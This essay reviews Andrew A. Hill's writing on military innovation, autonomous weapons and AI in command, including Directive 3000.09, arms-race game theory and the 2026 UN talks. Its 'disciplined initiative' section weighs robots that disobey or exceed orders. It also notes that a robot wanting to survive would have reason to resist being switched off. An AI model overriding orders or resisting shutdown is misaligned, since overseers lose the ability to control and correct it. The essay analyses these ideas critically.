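# Andrew A. Hill on autonomous weapons and AI in military decision-making

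## 2011 to 2016: a business scholar at the Army War College, and why armed forces resist new ideas

Andrew A. Hill is a management scholar at the US Army War College who writes about how armed forces adopt new technology. Since 2016 he has argued that the United States should develop weapons, and later command systems, that can make lethal decisions without a person's approval. He came to that position from the study of organisations. In his articles of 2015 and early 2016, he asked why armed forces reject useful ideas and hardly mentioned AI.

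An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose a warship carries a radar-guided gun to shoot down incoming missiles. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from first detecting a missile by radar, through tracking it and deciding to fire, to checking whether it is down. If a sailor must press a button before each burst, there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force. If the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches a screen and can switch it off, the human is on the loop. In that mode the gun is an autonomous weapon, whether or not the sailor stays in the room.

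The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that only advises a commander by recommending targets or ranking courses of action. Hill's later work deals with both the weapons and the advisory software.

### From Harvard to Carlisle

Hill has a doctorate in business administration from Harvard Business School and a master's degree in public policy from the University of California (U.S. Army War College, *Army War College announces first Chair of Strategic Leadership*, 2017). He taught at the War College from 2011 to 2019 and founded the Carlisle Scholars Program in 2014. In May 2017 the college launched his web journal on defence, War Room, and gave him the new Chair of Strategic Leadership. He left to become the first director of a start-up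 incubator at Lehigh University and returned in 2023 (War Room, *Andrew A. Hill*). By September 2025, when *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) addressed the problem of AI plans that commanders cannot understand, Hill held the college's General Brehon Burke Somervell chair of management.

The War College teaches the strategic level of war, above the handling of particular units and battles, to officers whom the services expect to become senior leaders. About 380 people graduate from the resident class each year. They come from all the services, with at most 60 per cent from the Army, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Celebrating the Worldwide Accomplishments of US Army War College Alumni*. A two-year non-resident course takes about as many students, mostly from the Army Reserve and National Guard.

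The Carlisle Scholars Program gives one seminar of these students less teaching and more time. Sanborn, a lieutenant colonel who took it in the class of 2021, describes 15 students split into three or four committees. Each committee spends a week or more investigating one aspect of a theme, then teaches it to the others. The students finish the core curriculum early and spend the spring on research for outside clients. Past classes studied command and control for the Joint Staff and ways of ending wars to inform the State Department's policy in Afghanistan. Students in the program still write the strategy paper and sit the oral examination that the college requires of everyone.

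Critics of extending this model to the whole college say that too many officers would treat the free hours as time off. Sanborn replies that the Army already trusts these people to command battalions, and that if they loaf, the fault lies in how the Army selects them. That is a fair point about character, but the students in the program volunteered for it, so their success is weak evidence about officers who did not volunteer.

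Hill's published views on educating senior officers fill a few paragraphs in each of his two articles on innovation, and none of those paragraphs are about AI. He wants officers to study how people come to know things. He and a co-author propose a syllabus that covers, in no great depth, deductive and inductive logic, what makes a theory good or bad, probability, statistics and the design of experiments. They write that most senior officers have no background in these subjects. Hill has since come to doubt that teaching officers to be sceptical is enough when it comes to AI.

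### The ideal combatant

Hill (2015), in *Military Innovation and Military Culture*, finds two faults in the common explanation that armed forces resist new ideas because discipline, hierarchy and respect for tradition leave little room for them. First, an obedient organisation may produce few new ideas, but it will efficiently put into practice those its chiefs endorse. Second, a general dislike of novelty cannot explain why a service welcomes one invention and resists another.

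Hill's own explanation starts with the organisational researcher Edgar Schein's definition of a culture as a set of assumptions that have worked well enough for a group to teach them to its new members. In an armed force, these include a picture of the ideal combatant: what makes a good commander or subordinate, what dangers they face, and how much they decide for themselves. Hill also borrows the historian Elting Morison's idea that armed forces are societies built around their weapons, so that changing a weapon changes somebody's place in the society. Hill therefore thinks cost and technical difficulty are poor predictors of which inventions will meet resistance.

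Drones are his best example. Successive generations of combat pilots flew very different aircraft, but they all risked sudden death in the air, and that danger gave them a common identity. Drone operators remain outside the group, even though drones have more in common with modern attack aircraft than early jet fighters do. The operators attack from relative safety, often at less risk than the ground crews who support the drones. A good drone operator is therefore evidence against the belief that an effective pilot must face danger. Pilots responded with ridicule, which Hill calls entirely predictable.

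The 2015 article mentions only briefly the Navy's reliance on the aircraft carrier as its main offensive weapon and the Army's devotion to "the heavy fight". Hill does not explain the mechanism in either case, but presumably officers gain prestige and promotion by serving on carriers and in armoured units, just as they do by flying aircraft.

Hill does better with two older cases. Before the First World War, the French high command adopted tactics in which small groups of infantry advanced under covering fire, but then returned to close-order assaults because its generals did not believe that frightened conscripts would keep going out of sight of their officers. Hill infers that commanders tend to welcome inventions that give them a clearer view and tighter control of their forces, and to resist those that hand decisions to subordinates. During the American Civil War, General James Ripley,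 the Union Army's chief of ordnance, opposed buying repeating rifles in quantity. The Henry rifle could fire at least sixteen rounds before reloading, while a competent soldier with a muzzle-loader managed two or three shots a minute. Ripley objected to adding yet more kinds of arms and ammunition. He also worried that soldiers would waste ammunition, and Hill grants that this concern had some basis.

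From such cases Hill draws up a list of what armed forces tend to resist:

- changes to accepted ideas of physical courage
- a worse balance of risk in attack or defence
- less control over the effects of an operation
- decisions moving down the ranks
- equipment that is less uniform and harder to substitute

Autonomous weapons would run into several of these at once. Switching one on does not demonstrate courage, and the decision to fire leaves the chain of command altogether. Hill does not draw that conclusion in 2015, but he does say that resistance on moral grounds "is often appropriate", and gives the American military's abandonment of offensive chemical and biological weapons as an example.

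Senior officers are best placed to push a change through, but they owe their rank to the culture it would upset. Hill therefore puts less faith in heroic leaders than in the conditions they can create: education, war games and simulations that expose new problems, and career paths. In the 1920s Admiral William Moffett made sure that naval aviators served in posts that required knowledge of surface warfare, and that non-aviators could command aviation units. Pilots could then rise to admiral, and the rest of the Navy came to see them as naval officers.

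### Systems of denial

Hill and Gerras (2016), in *Systems of Denial*, turned from the kinds of invention that provoke resistance to the arguments people use to resist them. Stephen Gerras, a behavioural scientist at the War College, had served more than 25 years in the Army. Their article, in the Naval War College Review's *Winter 2016 Full Issue* (2016), starts from a trade-off in management theory. Successful organisations concentrate on getting better at what they already do, which makes them bad at noticing that conditions have changed. Armed forces are especially prone to this because in peacetime they have no real competitor and have to invent one, in war games and scenarios based on their existing beliefs.

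Hill and Gerras call a fact that contradicts those beliefs an anomaly. They adapt the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how scientists protect failing theories to describe three ways organisations dispose of anomalies. All three have honest uses, which is partly why their abuse is hard to spot.

The easiest response to an anomaly is to discredit the person who reports it. Opponents can say that the critic lacks the credentials or classified information to judge, has an interest in the outcome, or is a fool. Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Macgregor, who proposed far-reaching changes to the Army in a 1997 book, was dismissed as a complainer at best and a heretic at worst. A large institution looks bad when it attacks a lone officer, so it often leaves the attacks to outsiders.

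If attacking the messenger fails, the organisation can question the data. One way is to claim that somebody made a mistake. Early in the Second World War, American submarine crews repeatedly reported that the Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep and failed to explode, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. It sent an officer to watch them. He found no fault with their work, but his report still blamed them. The Navy did not have a working design until the summer of 1943. Another way is to claim that the evidence comes from a situation too different to be relevant, as American strategists did when they dismissed the French defeat in Vietnam because France was a declining colonial power.

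An organisation can also repeat the experiment in a way that makes it fail. Early in the twentieth century William Sims, a young American naval officer, reported astonishing gunnery results to the Bureau of Ordnance, achieved with changes to equipment and training that he had taken from the Royal Navy. The Navy ignored him. He kept writing and was eventually told that his results were impossible, because the bureau had tried his method and found that a gun crew could not raise and lower the gun fast enough to keep it on target. But the bureau had run the trial on land, and the method depended on the roll of a ship at sea. By raising the gun on the down roll and lowering it on the up roll, a crew could use the ship's motion to help keep the gun on target. Hill and Gerras do not claim to know whether the bureau excluded this motion on purpose.

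When neither the source nor the data will give way, people can alter the theory. Hill and Gerras treat a military theory as a prediction of the form "if x, then y", and each part offers an escape:

- *Redefine y.* Convoys beat the German submarines in the First World War. Afterwards British naval planners stressed that convoy escorts had sunk only 20 of the 178 submarines destroyed, though the purpose of a convoy was to get merchant ships safely to port.
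- *Redefine x.* If the aircraft carrier can no longer strike a strong enemy from a safe distance, its defenders can call it a symbol of American power, and nobody can measure how well a symbol is doing.
- *Add a condition, so that the prediction reads "if w and x, then y".* When British assaults failed with terrible losses in the Boer War, European believers in the offensive explained that the British had lacked the proper spirit.

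Adding a condition to a theory can be good science. Nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Two mathematicians calculated where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. The new condition had put Newton's theory to a harder test. But adding "spirit" made the theory of the offensive impossible to test, because every later failure could also be blamed on a lack of spirit.

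The six remedies follow from this diagnosis. Leaders should meet regularly with a team to write down three to five core assumptions and the events that would prove each one wrong. They should send officers to work in universities, laboratories, private firms and foreign forces, because experts owe their standing to the prevailing theory and are often the last to see its faults. They should allow more experiments, planned and unplanned, and value surprising results. In the 2002 Millennium Challenge war game, the opposing force fought in unexpected ways and produced a startling outcome, but the organisers reset the game and removed what had caused it. Leaders should also revise old theories only in ways that make them easier to refute, and set up separate units whose survival depends on the new idea.

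### When resistance is right

In most of the military cases in these two articles, the innovator turned out to be right. Sims's gunnery worked and the convoys saved the shipping, so the people who objected look foolish, but they did not know the outcome when they objected. Kuo (2021) similarly complains that theories of military innovation generally explain when major change occurs but assume that it increases military power. Kuo also warns against relying on innovation to close a wide gap between a country's commitments and its resources. That warning is awkward for Hill and Gerras, who open with General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying that innovation is imperative because the military's ends are fixed and its means are declining.

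They leave out cases like the Army's Future Combat Systems programme. The plan was to equip brigades with lighter armoured vehicles, drones and sensors on a single network, on the theory that soldiers who knew where the enemy was would need less armour. The Army's leaders embraced the programme and spent billions of dollars on it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it in 2009 because he concluded that the vehicles did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan about close combat and roadside bombs. Stronger and earlier resistance to the programme would have saved a good deal of money.

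Hill's theory of culture can explain the enthusiasm, since the network was supposed to give commanders the clear view and close control that he says they like. It could equally explain resistance, because lighter vehicles went against the Army's attachment to heavy forces. Hill gives no way of weighing one item on his list against another, so the list predicts both outcomes, which is a defect by the standard he and Gerras set a year later.

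Hill and Gerras do offer a procedure for telling a good idea from a bad one in advance, though it doesn't settle the question by itself. A claim deserves a hearing if its supporters will state beforehand what result would make them give it up, and then run a trial that could produce that result. Their call for "equal opportunity skeptics" is aimed at people who go easy on old ideas, but it applies to new ideas too. For Future Combat Systems, the Army would have had to predict the losses of a lightly armoured, well-informed unit in a close-range ambush and name the figure at which it would stop the programme. Their advice to start with a small unit that has to prove itself on a current mission would also have kept the cost of failure down.

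How much this helps depends on how much a peacetime trial can show. An article on disruptive innovation in Military Strategy Magazine argues that only combat can settle whether an innovation has succeeded, and Hill and Gerras concede that in peace it is hard to conclude that any theory is right or wrong. Trials can still weed out ideas that fail by their own standards, but they cannot protect an organisation from leaders who reset the game. Enthusiasts can also misuse the charge of denial. An official who blames every objection on hidebound culture is attacking the critic's motives, which Hill and Gerras list as a way to kill the messenger.

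Their one extended example about autonomy shows where their method has difficulty. They take the principle "All weapons-release decisions require a human input", which puts a human in the loop for every drone strike. The principle is universal, so a single case in which we would accept a machine's decision to kill would refute it. Its defenders may then limit it to stated conditions, and critics can test the narrower version, or they may drop it and start developing a theory of full autonomy.

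But Hill and Gerras treat the principle as if it were a forecast, which one contrary fact can disprove, when it is a rule of conduct. A rule can be worth keeping even if breaking it would do better in some cases, because people in the middle of a war may be bad at recognising those cases or too eager to find them. Hill and Gerras do not consider this, and they do not specify a, b and c. In December 2016 Hill proposed five tests for autonomous weapons.

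## December 2016: five tests for autonomous weapons and the case for building them

In *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind*, Hill and Thompson (2016) warn against calling a weapon impossible. Their example is the programme for the Army-Navy football game of 29 November 1941, which carried a photograph of the battleship *Arizona* with a caption noting that no bomb had yet sunk a battleship. Japanese aircraft sank the *Arizona* eight days later. Gregg Thompson was an Army colonel who taught at the War College and had earlier directed the development of new capabilities at Fort Leonard Wood.

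They argue against a promise by Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, that the United States "will always have a human being in decision-making about the use of force". They accept that in 2016 machines could not yet tell friend from enemy well enough, and that people had good cause to dread them, but they think it is a mistake to treat those limits as permanent. In their view, a policy cannot change what the technology will eventually be able to do, but it can make Americans find out later than their adversaries. They want leaders to stop making the promise and instead set milestones for research, and they propose five.

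### The five tests

In the hostage rescue test, a team of armed robots enters a building where captors are holding hostages. The rooms are cramped, the sensors work poorly, and the moment to shoot passes too quickly for anyone outside to give permission. The robots pass the test if they finish faster than the best human teams and make fewer mistakes. They would replace both the soldier who decides whom to shoot and the supervisor who might approve the shot.

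This is the only one of the five tests with a measurable threshold, but Hill and Thompson do not explain how to weigh a dead hostage against an escaped captor, or how many runs the test would require. If the best human teams killed a hostage in one run out of a hundred, the robots would need about 300 runs without killing one before the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the robots' rate was lower.

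A good score would also not settle who is responsible for the remaining mistakes. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, imagines a robot that clears a building and kills noncombatants. The programmer may not have foreseen the situation, and the commander may have been unable to predict what the robot would do. Armies could hold the commander responsible anyway, as they generally do for crimes by a unit, and commanders would then use such robots cautiously. But Horowitz doubts that this is fair when the machine malfunctions. Ramos (2026), a veteran, still argues for human judgment despite human error. *We Shot the Wrong People* begins with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan.

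The paratrooper test is based on D-Day, when American paratroopers landed scattered across Normandy, lost touch with their commanders and formed improvised units that pursued their objectives. The testers would scatter robots in a place without communications. To pass, the robots must organise themselves into teams and achieve an objective with neither a remote commander nor a junior leader on the ground to direct them.

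To pass the B.A. Baracus test, robots must do the work of a mechanic or field engineer, modifying or building equipment from whatever is at hand to get past a problem nobody planned for. The test is named after the mechanic in the 1980s television series *The A-Team* who turned ordinary vehicles into armoured cars. Hill and Thompson's real-world example is the "rhino", a modification that let American tanks burst through the hedgerows of Normandy.

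In the spontaneous doctrine test, testers deliberately give the robots the wrong organisation or equipment for their objective and let them experiment until they find a better way to fight. Doctrine is an armed force's accepted way of fighting, which officers currently write. Hill and Thompson expect robots to organise themselves in ways no person would choose, because the division into land, sea and air forces reflects the limits of human minds. Hill and Thompson do not specify how much better the new method has to be.

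### A machine that may disobey

In the disciplined initiative test, testers give robots orders that do not fit the situation, cut off contact with their commanders and leave the robots to decide whether to obey. Hill and Thompson have in mind two kinds of disobedience by junior commanders. One is exceeding orders to exploit an unexpected opening, which the US military calls disciplined initiative. The other is refusing an order because it is illegal, immoral or excessively risky.

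A robot that wrongly refuses to fire poses a very different danger from one that wrongly exceeds its orders. The first leaves a target standing, which can lead to deaths, while the second may attack something that no person chose, perhaps after a ceasefire that was not communicated to it. A colonel tolerates initiative in a captain because they share training and purposes, and because the Army can court-martial the captain. Hill and Thompson do not suggest what would replace those assurances with a robot.

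It is also unclear how anyone would score the test. If experienced officers judge which disobedience was justified, the test measures agreement with officers and cannot show that the robots are better. If the judges go by results, a reckless robot that gets lucky will pass. Such a machine could fit into a chain of command if it were free to refuse any attack but could exceed its orders only within an area, a period and a class of targets that a person had set. Hill and Thompson do not consider such limits.

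They end with a question about survival. Good robots will be expensive, so they must want to preserve themselves, yet they must also accept certain destruction when the goal is worth it, as Spock does in *Star Trek II*. But a robot can avoid waste without a desire to survive. Its commander could assign it a value and let it accept its own loss whenever the objective was worth more. A real desire to survive would also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off. If it could refuse excessively risky orders as well, it would have a personal stake in deciding which orders to refuse.

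### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Hill and Thompson treat Carter's promise as Defense Department policy. They add that the policy "expressly forbids even the development" of autonomous systems that can choose and attack targets when communications fail. Neither claim matches the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version of Directive 3000.09 that Carter had signed as deputy secretary and that was in force when they wrote.

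The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Carter's words can also be read that way.

Under the 2012 text, three groups of weapons could go through the ordinary approval process:

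- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything else, once before formal development and again before fielding. The sentence about lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, which were not to start picking their own targets if they lost contact. The same three officials could still approve a weapon that broke this rule. Hill and Thompson were wrong about the text but may well have been right about its effect, since a developer facing two senior reviews and a reluctant secretary had little reason to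 begin.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, no longer contains the sentence about lost communications. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the phrase about human judgment did not change and that the senior review is essentially the same. An important addition requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

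The 2023 text would restrict some of Hill and Thompson's robots more than others. It does not rule out a robot for hostage rescue, if the senior officials approve. But a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or missions requires a new review, and a robot that invents a way of fighting in mid-battle may make such a change. To pass the disciplined initiative test, a robot must set itself a new objective at a point where the directive would have it stop or ask.

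The policy may soon become law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, and bar autonomous systems from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Carter's promise now has little influence on policy, and the department is reorganising itself around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before.

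### How far the machines have come

Weapons with some autonomy had existed for years when Hill and Thompson wrote. Horowitz points to ships' anti-missile guns, which can fire by themselves, and to Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it. The Harpy will attack that radar on the roof of a school as readily as on a military base, so it has far less discrimination than a hostage rescue demands. In November 2026 activists reported that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that such use was not widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such strikes show that a drone can attack without permission, but not that it makes fewer mistakes than the best soldiers.

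Experiments have shown parts of two other abilities. In October 2016, the Defense Department released 103 small unarmed drones from fighter jets, and they flew in formation and made decisions collectively. But the drones could communicate with one another, which made their task easier than the paratroopers'. In a 2020 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights, partly with head-on gun attacks that the rules forbid human pilots to practise. Those attacks were a small example of spontaneous doctrine, though the AI had perfect information about its opponent's position.

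The B.A. Baracus test is probably the furthest from anything armed forces have shown in public. Writing about disciplined initiative in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) said that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences. They want a person to approve every choice of target, and accept that this will slow decisions. AI has improved a good deal since September 2025, so their assessment of its abilities may already be out of date, but a machine would still need to interpret a commander's intent to determine when disobeying an order would serve it.

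### The arms-race argument

Hill and Thompson argued briefly that the United States should develop these weapons now, to keep its military lead and to enter any later arms control talks "from a position of strength". Hill and Gerras (2024) set out the strategic case in full in *Beyond Belief*, the last of three essays on AI in command. By then the subject had widened from robots to what they call empowered military AI (EMAI), which itself makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under uncertainty. Their argument relies partly on claims about human intuition and the speed of war from the two earlier essays, and partly on a forecast of what Russia and China will do.

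Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to build EMAI for three reasons. Their working-age populations are shrinking, and machines can make up for missing recruits. Authoritarian rulers also fear their own armies, and a machine will not join a coup. Both governments also fear falling behind the United States. Hill and Gerras infer these motives from circumstances and do not cite a Russian or Chinese programme as evidence. The point about coups also partly weakens their argument, because a ruler who fears disloyal officers will want obedient machines and has no use for one that could pass the disciplined initiative test.

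Hill and Gerras say that "simple game theory" points the same way, without working it out. Suppose that each side can build EMAI or hold back, and score the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American score first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both end up with 2 when they could each have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on assuming that a lead over the rival is worth more than restraint on both sides, and that falling behind is worse than an arms race.

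| American preference | US builds alone | Both hold back | Both build | Rival builds alone | Best choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead over mutual restraint | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| Mutual restraint over a lead | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Do the same as the rival |
| Anything over an arms race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Do the opposite of the rival |

The last row is plausible. Horowitz raises the possibility that autonomous weapons from several countries could interact unpredictably, much as high-speed trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", when they sent the stock market plunging. A government that took this risk seriously enough might prefer to fall behind.

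Hill and Gerras tie their game theory to fear of the United States, but that fear supports only the assumption that falling behind is worse than a race. A government with that fear might still hold back if it believed the United States would too. Shrinking populations and fear of coups matter more to the argument, because they would make EMAI attractive to Russia and China even if the United States had none. If those motives are strong enough, Russia and China will build it regardless, and the United States does best to build it too, unless it would rather fall behind than race.

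If they are weaker, much depends on whether the United States trusts its rival to hold back. If the middle row's scores are treated as real values and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If falling behind would be a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed seven eighths. Few governments would be that sure of a rival without inspections, so it matters a great deal whether a treaty can provide them.

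Hill and Gerras propose a safeguard in case they are wrong about the technology. EMAI should have to beat the best human experts in fair and rigorous tests, and repeated failure would show that the sceptics were right. But they expect reaching that conclusion to take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. In 2016 they had wanted believers in a theory to name the events that would prove it wrong. A programme that can fail its tests for decades before it is judged a failure falls well short of that standard. They also ask planners to replace "unproven assumptions of human superiority" with the equally unproven assumption that superior machines are inevitable.

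### Whether a treaty could come first

Hill and Gerras write that moral objections have "a dismal record" of stopping terrible weapons, and that governments do better at controlling a weapon after both sides have it. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow fit that pattern. They conclude from this that moral concerns should not limit the development of EMAI, but that does not follow, because an objection can be right even if governments usually ignore it.

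They also understate the record of weapons bans. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them a standard weapon, and none has done so since. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 under a treaty that nearly every country has joined, although Syria used nerve gas after joining. In 2015 Hill himself had cited chemical and biological weapons as his example of justified moral resistance. The 1972 ban on biological weapons better supports his later view, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect this.

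Autonomous weapons seem closer to biological weapons than to blinding lasers. Blinding lasers had limited military use, but a weapon that can fire without human approval has an obvious advantage in a fast fight. Its autonomy is also easy to hide. Scharre notes that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems have modes with varying levels of autonomy. An inspector could count the launchers and still not know how autonomously they would operate in a war.

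Campaigners for a treaty, however, have a strong argument for setting rules before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate. Hill's early work supports this argument. If armed forces are societies built around their weapons, a force that has organised itself around autonomous weapons will resist giving them up, so a country that builds them first and negotiates later will face opposition to the negotiation from its own armed forces.

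Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In November 2026 Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

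Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting closely for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. Around 2 a.m. on the last day, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The states have until 2028 and have not settled whether the result will be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty could now write one among themselves outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

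Hill and Gerras write, "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." In Geneva, countries without these weapons had seats and wrote the proposal, but they could not get the countries building them to accept it. To that extent, Hill and Gerras are right about power. But the United States was negotiating from strength and used its position to weaken the rules. Their plan depends on a government arming itself in order to bargain and then actually bargaining. They call for new experts and institutions to control EMAI, but they do not name a limit that Washington should propose or a way to verify compliance.

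## September 2024: the case against relying on human judgment in fast wars

Hill and Gerras's call for empowered military AI rests on two claims they had defended earlier in September 2024. They deny that human judgment is inherently better than a machine's, and they say that even good human judgment will fail once a war moves at machine speed. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a machine with worse judgment than a colonel might still be the better choice if the colonel has only two seconds to think.

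### Three kinds of intuition

In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Hill and Gerras argue against the belief that people must control lethal decisions because they have an intuition that machines lack. They use the definition of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who described intuition as fast problem-solving whose reasoning the expert cannot explain in detail. They think defenders of human control use the word to mean three different things.

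Metaphysical intuition is knowledge from a spiritual source. Someone who believes that God guides the human conscience will doubt that a machine can receive the same guidance. Hill and Gerras reject this belief as a basis for policy because no test could make the believer give it up. That is a fair reply to a prediction about whether humans or machines will make fewer mistakes. But many religious people would object to a machine that kills, however accurate it was, and a performance test would not address that objection.

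Evolutionary intuition consists of the gut feelings that kept our ancestors alive. Hill and Gerras accept that these feelings are fast and often useful, but the same feelings also lead people to believe that the earth is flat and that attractive people are cleverer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom they quote, observed that leaders rely on intuition most when they are least certain. Hill and Gerras answer the argument that AI cannot match abilities it did not evolve by saying that a system should be judged by how well it achieves human goals, whatever process it uses.

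Expert intuition is the most serious of the three, and the research on it is mixed. Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and pilots at work. An experienced firefighter arriving at a blaze recalls a similar fire, takes the approach that worked then and checks it against the details of this one. If it does not fit, he tries another. The best experts do this quickly and well. Paul Meehl compared the predictions of psychologists and other professionals with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better, though many were crude. Unlike formulas, experts also often reach different conclusions when shown the same information twice.

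Kahneman reconciled these results with three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- the environment is regular enough to be predictable
- the expert can practise in it repeatedly
- feedback on each decision is quick and clear

Hill and Gerras conclude that real expertise in war can hardly develop outside a long conflict. Few officers fight many battles, conditions change between them, and the results are slow to appear and hard to interpret. Bad decisions also kill some of the people who might have learned from them. A firefighter sees within minutes whether the water is working. War is usually more like the work of a psychologist who predicts that a patient will relapse and may wait years to find out, or never hear.

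They argue that armed forces should test whether human judgment is superior to that of machines instead of assuming it. They do not claim that human judgment is inferior, and they allow that expert intuition may pass the test. War Room's introduction to the essay goes further, describing AI as "poised to surpass" the most experienced commanders.

### What a machine could learn from war

Kahneman's conditions are a problem for AI too. Suppose a general bombs a bridge and the enemy's advance stops. The bombing may have stopped it, or the enemy may have run out of fuel or never meant to go further. The general draws a shaky lesson, and an AI trained on the records of the battle has no better evidence. Hill and Gerras point out that an AI can survive its mistakes, but that helps only if somebody can tell which decisions were mistakes. Statistical formulas beat experts in noisy settings because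 they pick up weak patterns that hold steady from case to case, but in war the enemy tries to break those patterns.

Hill and Gerras want EMAI to be proven in simulated battles. An AI could also train in them by fighting copies of itself millions of times, with a clear result each time. AI mastered Go through such self-play. But a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, while a war simulator relies on its designers' guesses about when a frightened battalion will break or a government will ask for peace. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) similarly object in *AI Command and Staff* that a simulation that starts from bad data can teach the wrong lessons. Self-play should therefore work well for problems that depend mostly on physics, such as intercepting a missile, and much less well for problems that depend on what the enemy wants.

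Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, come close to the opposite conclusion from Hill and Gerras. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which settles what each outcome is worth. Whether a truck is carrying rockets is a matter of prediction. How many bystanders an army may kill to destroy it is a matter of judgment. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgment more important in war. They sort military tasks by how good the data are and how easily people can define the goal:

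| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to define** | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Goal hard to define** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft a military plan, and a machine may now be able to predict quite well what a commander would want. But predicting a commander's values does not give a machine the authority to set them. Meehl compared predictions, so his results are evidence about only the predictive part of a decision to kill. Goldfarb and Lindsay also allow more use of autonomous weapons than their conclusion suggests. They say that one human judgment can cover many cases if people can specify in advance what a machine should do and when.

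### The chocolate factory

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras grant for the sake of argument that human judgment is superior, and ask whether people could use it in a fast war. The title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they fall behind, they eat some and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through and orders the belt to go faster.

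Their target is "humans with AI" (HWAI), the approach in which AI advises and people make the key decisions. They set out its logic in four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot replicate.
3. People and machines together have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

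Hill and Gerras reject the conclusion because a team can have every ability it needs and still perform badly if its members get in each other's way.

A hypothetical officer must approve each strike that an AI recommends. The AI sends 60 recommendations an hour, but a proper review takes three minutes, so the officer can handle only 20. The backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 240 after six hours, which would take 12 hours to clear even if no new recommendations arrived. Many of the old ones are already useless because the targets have moved.

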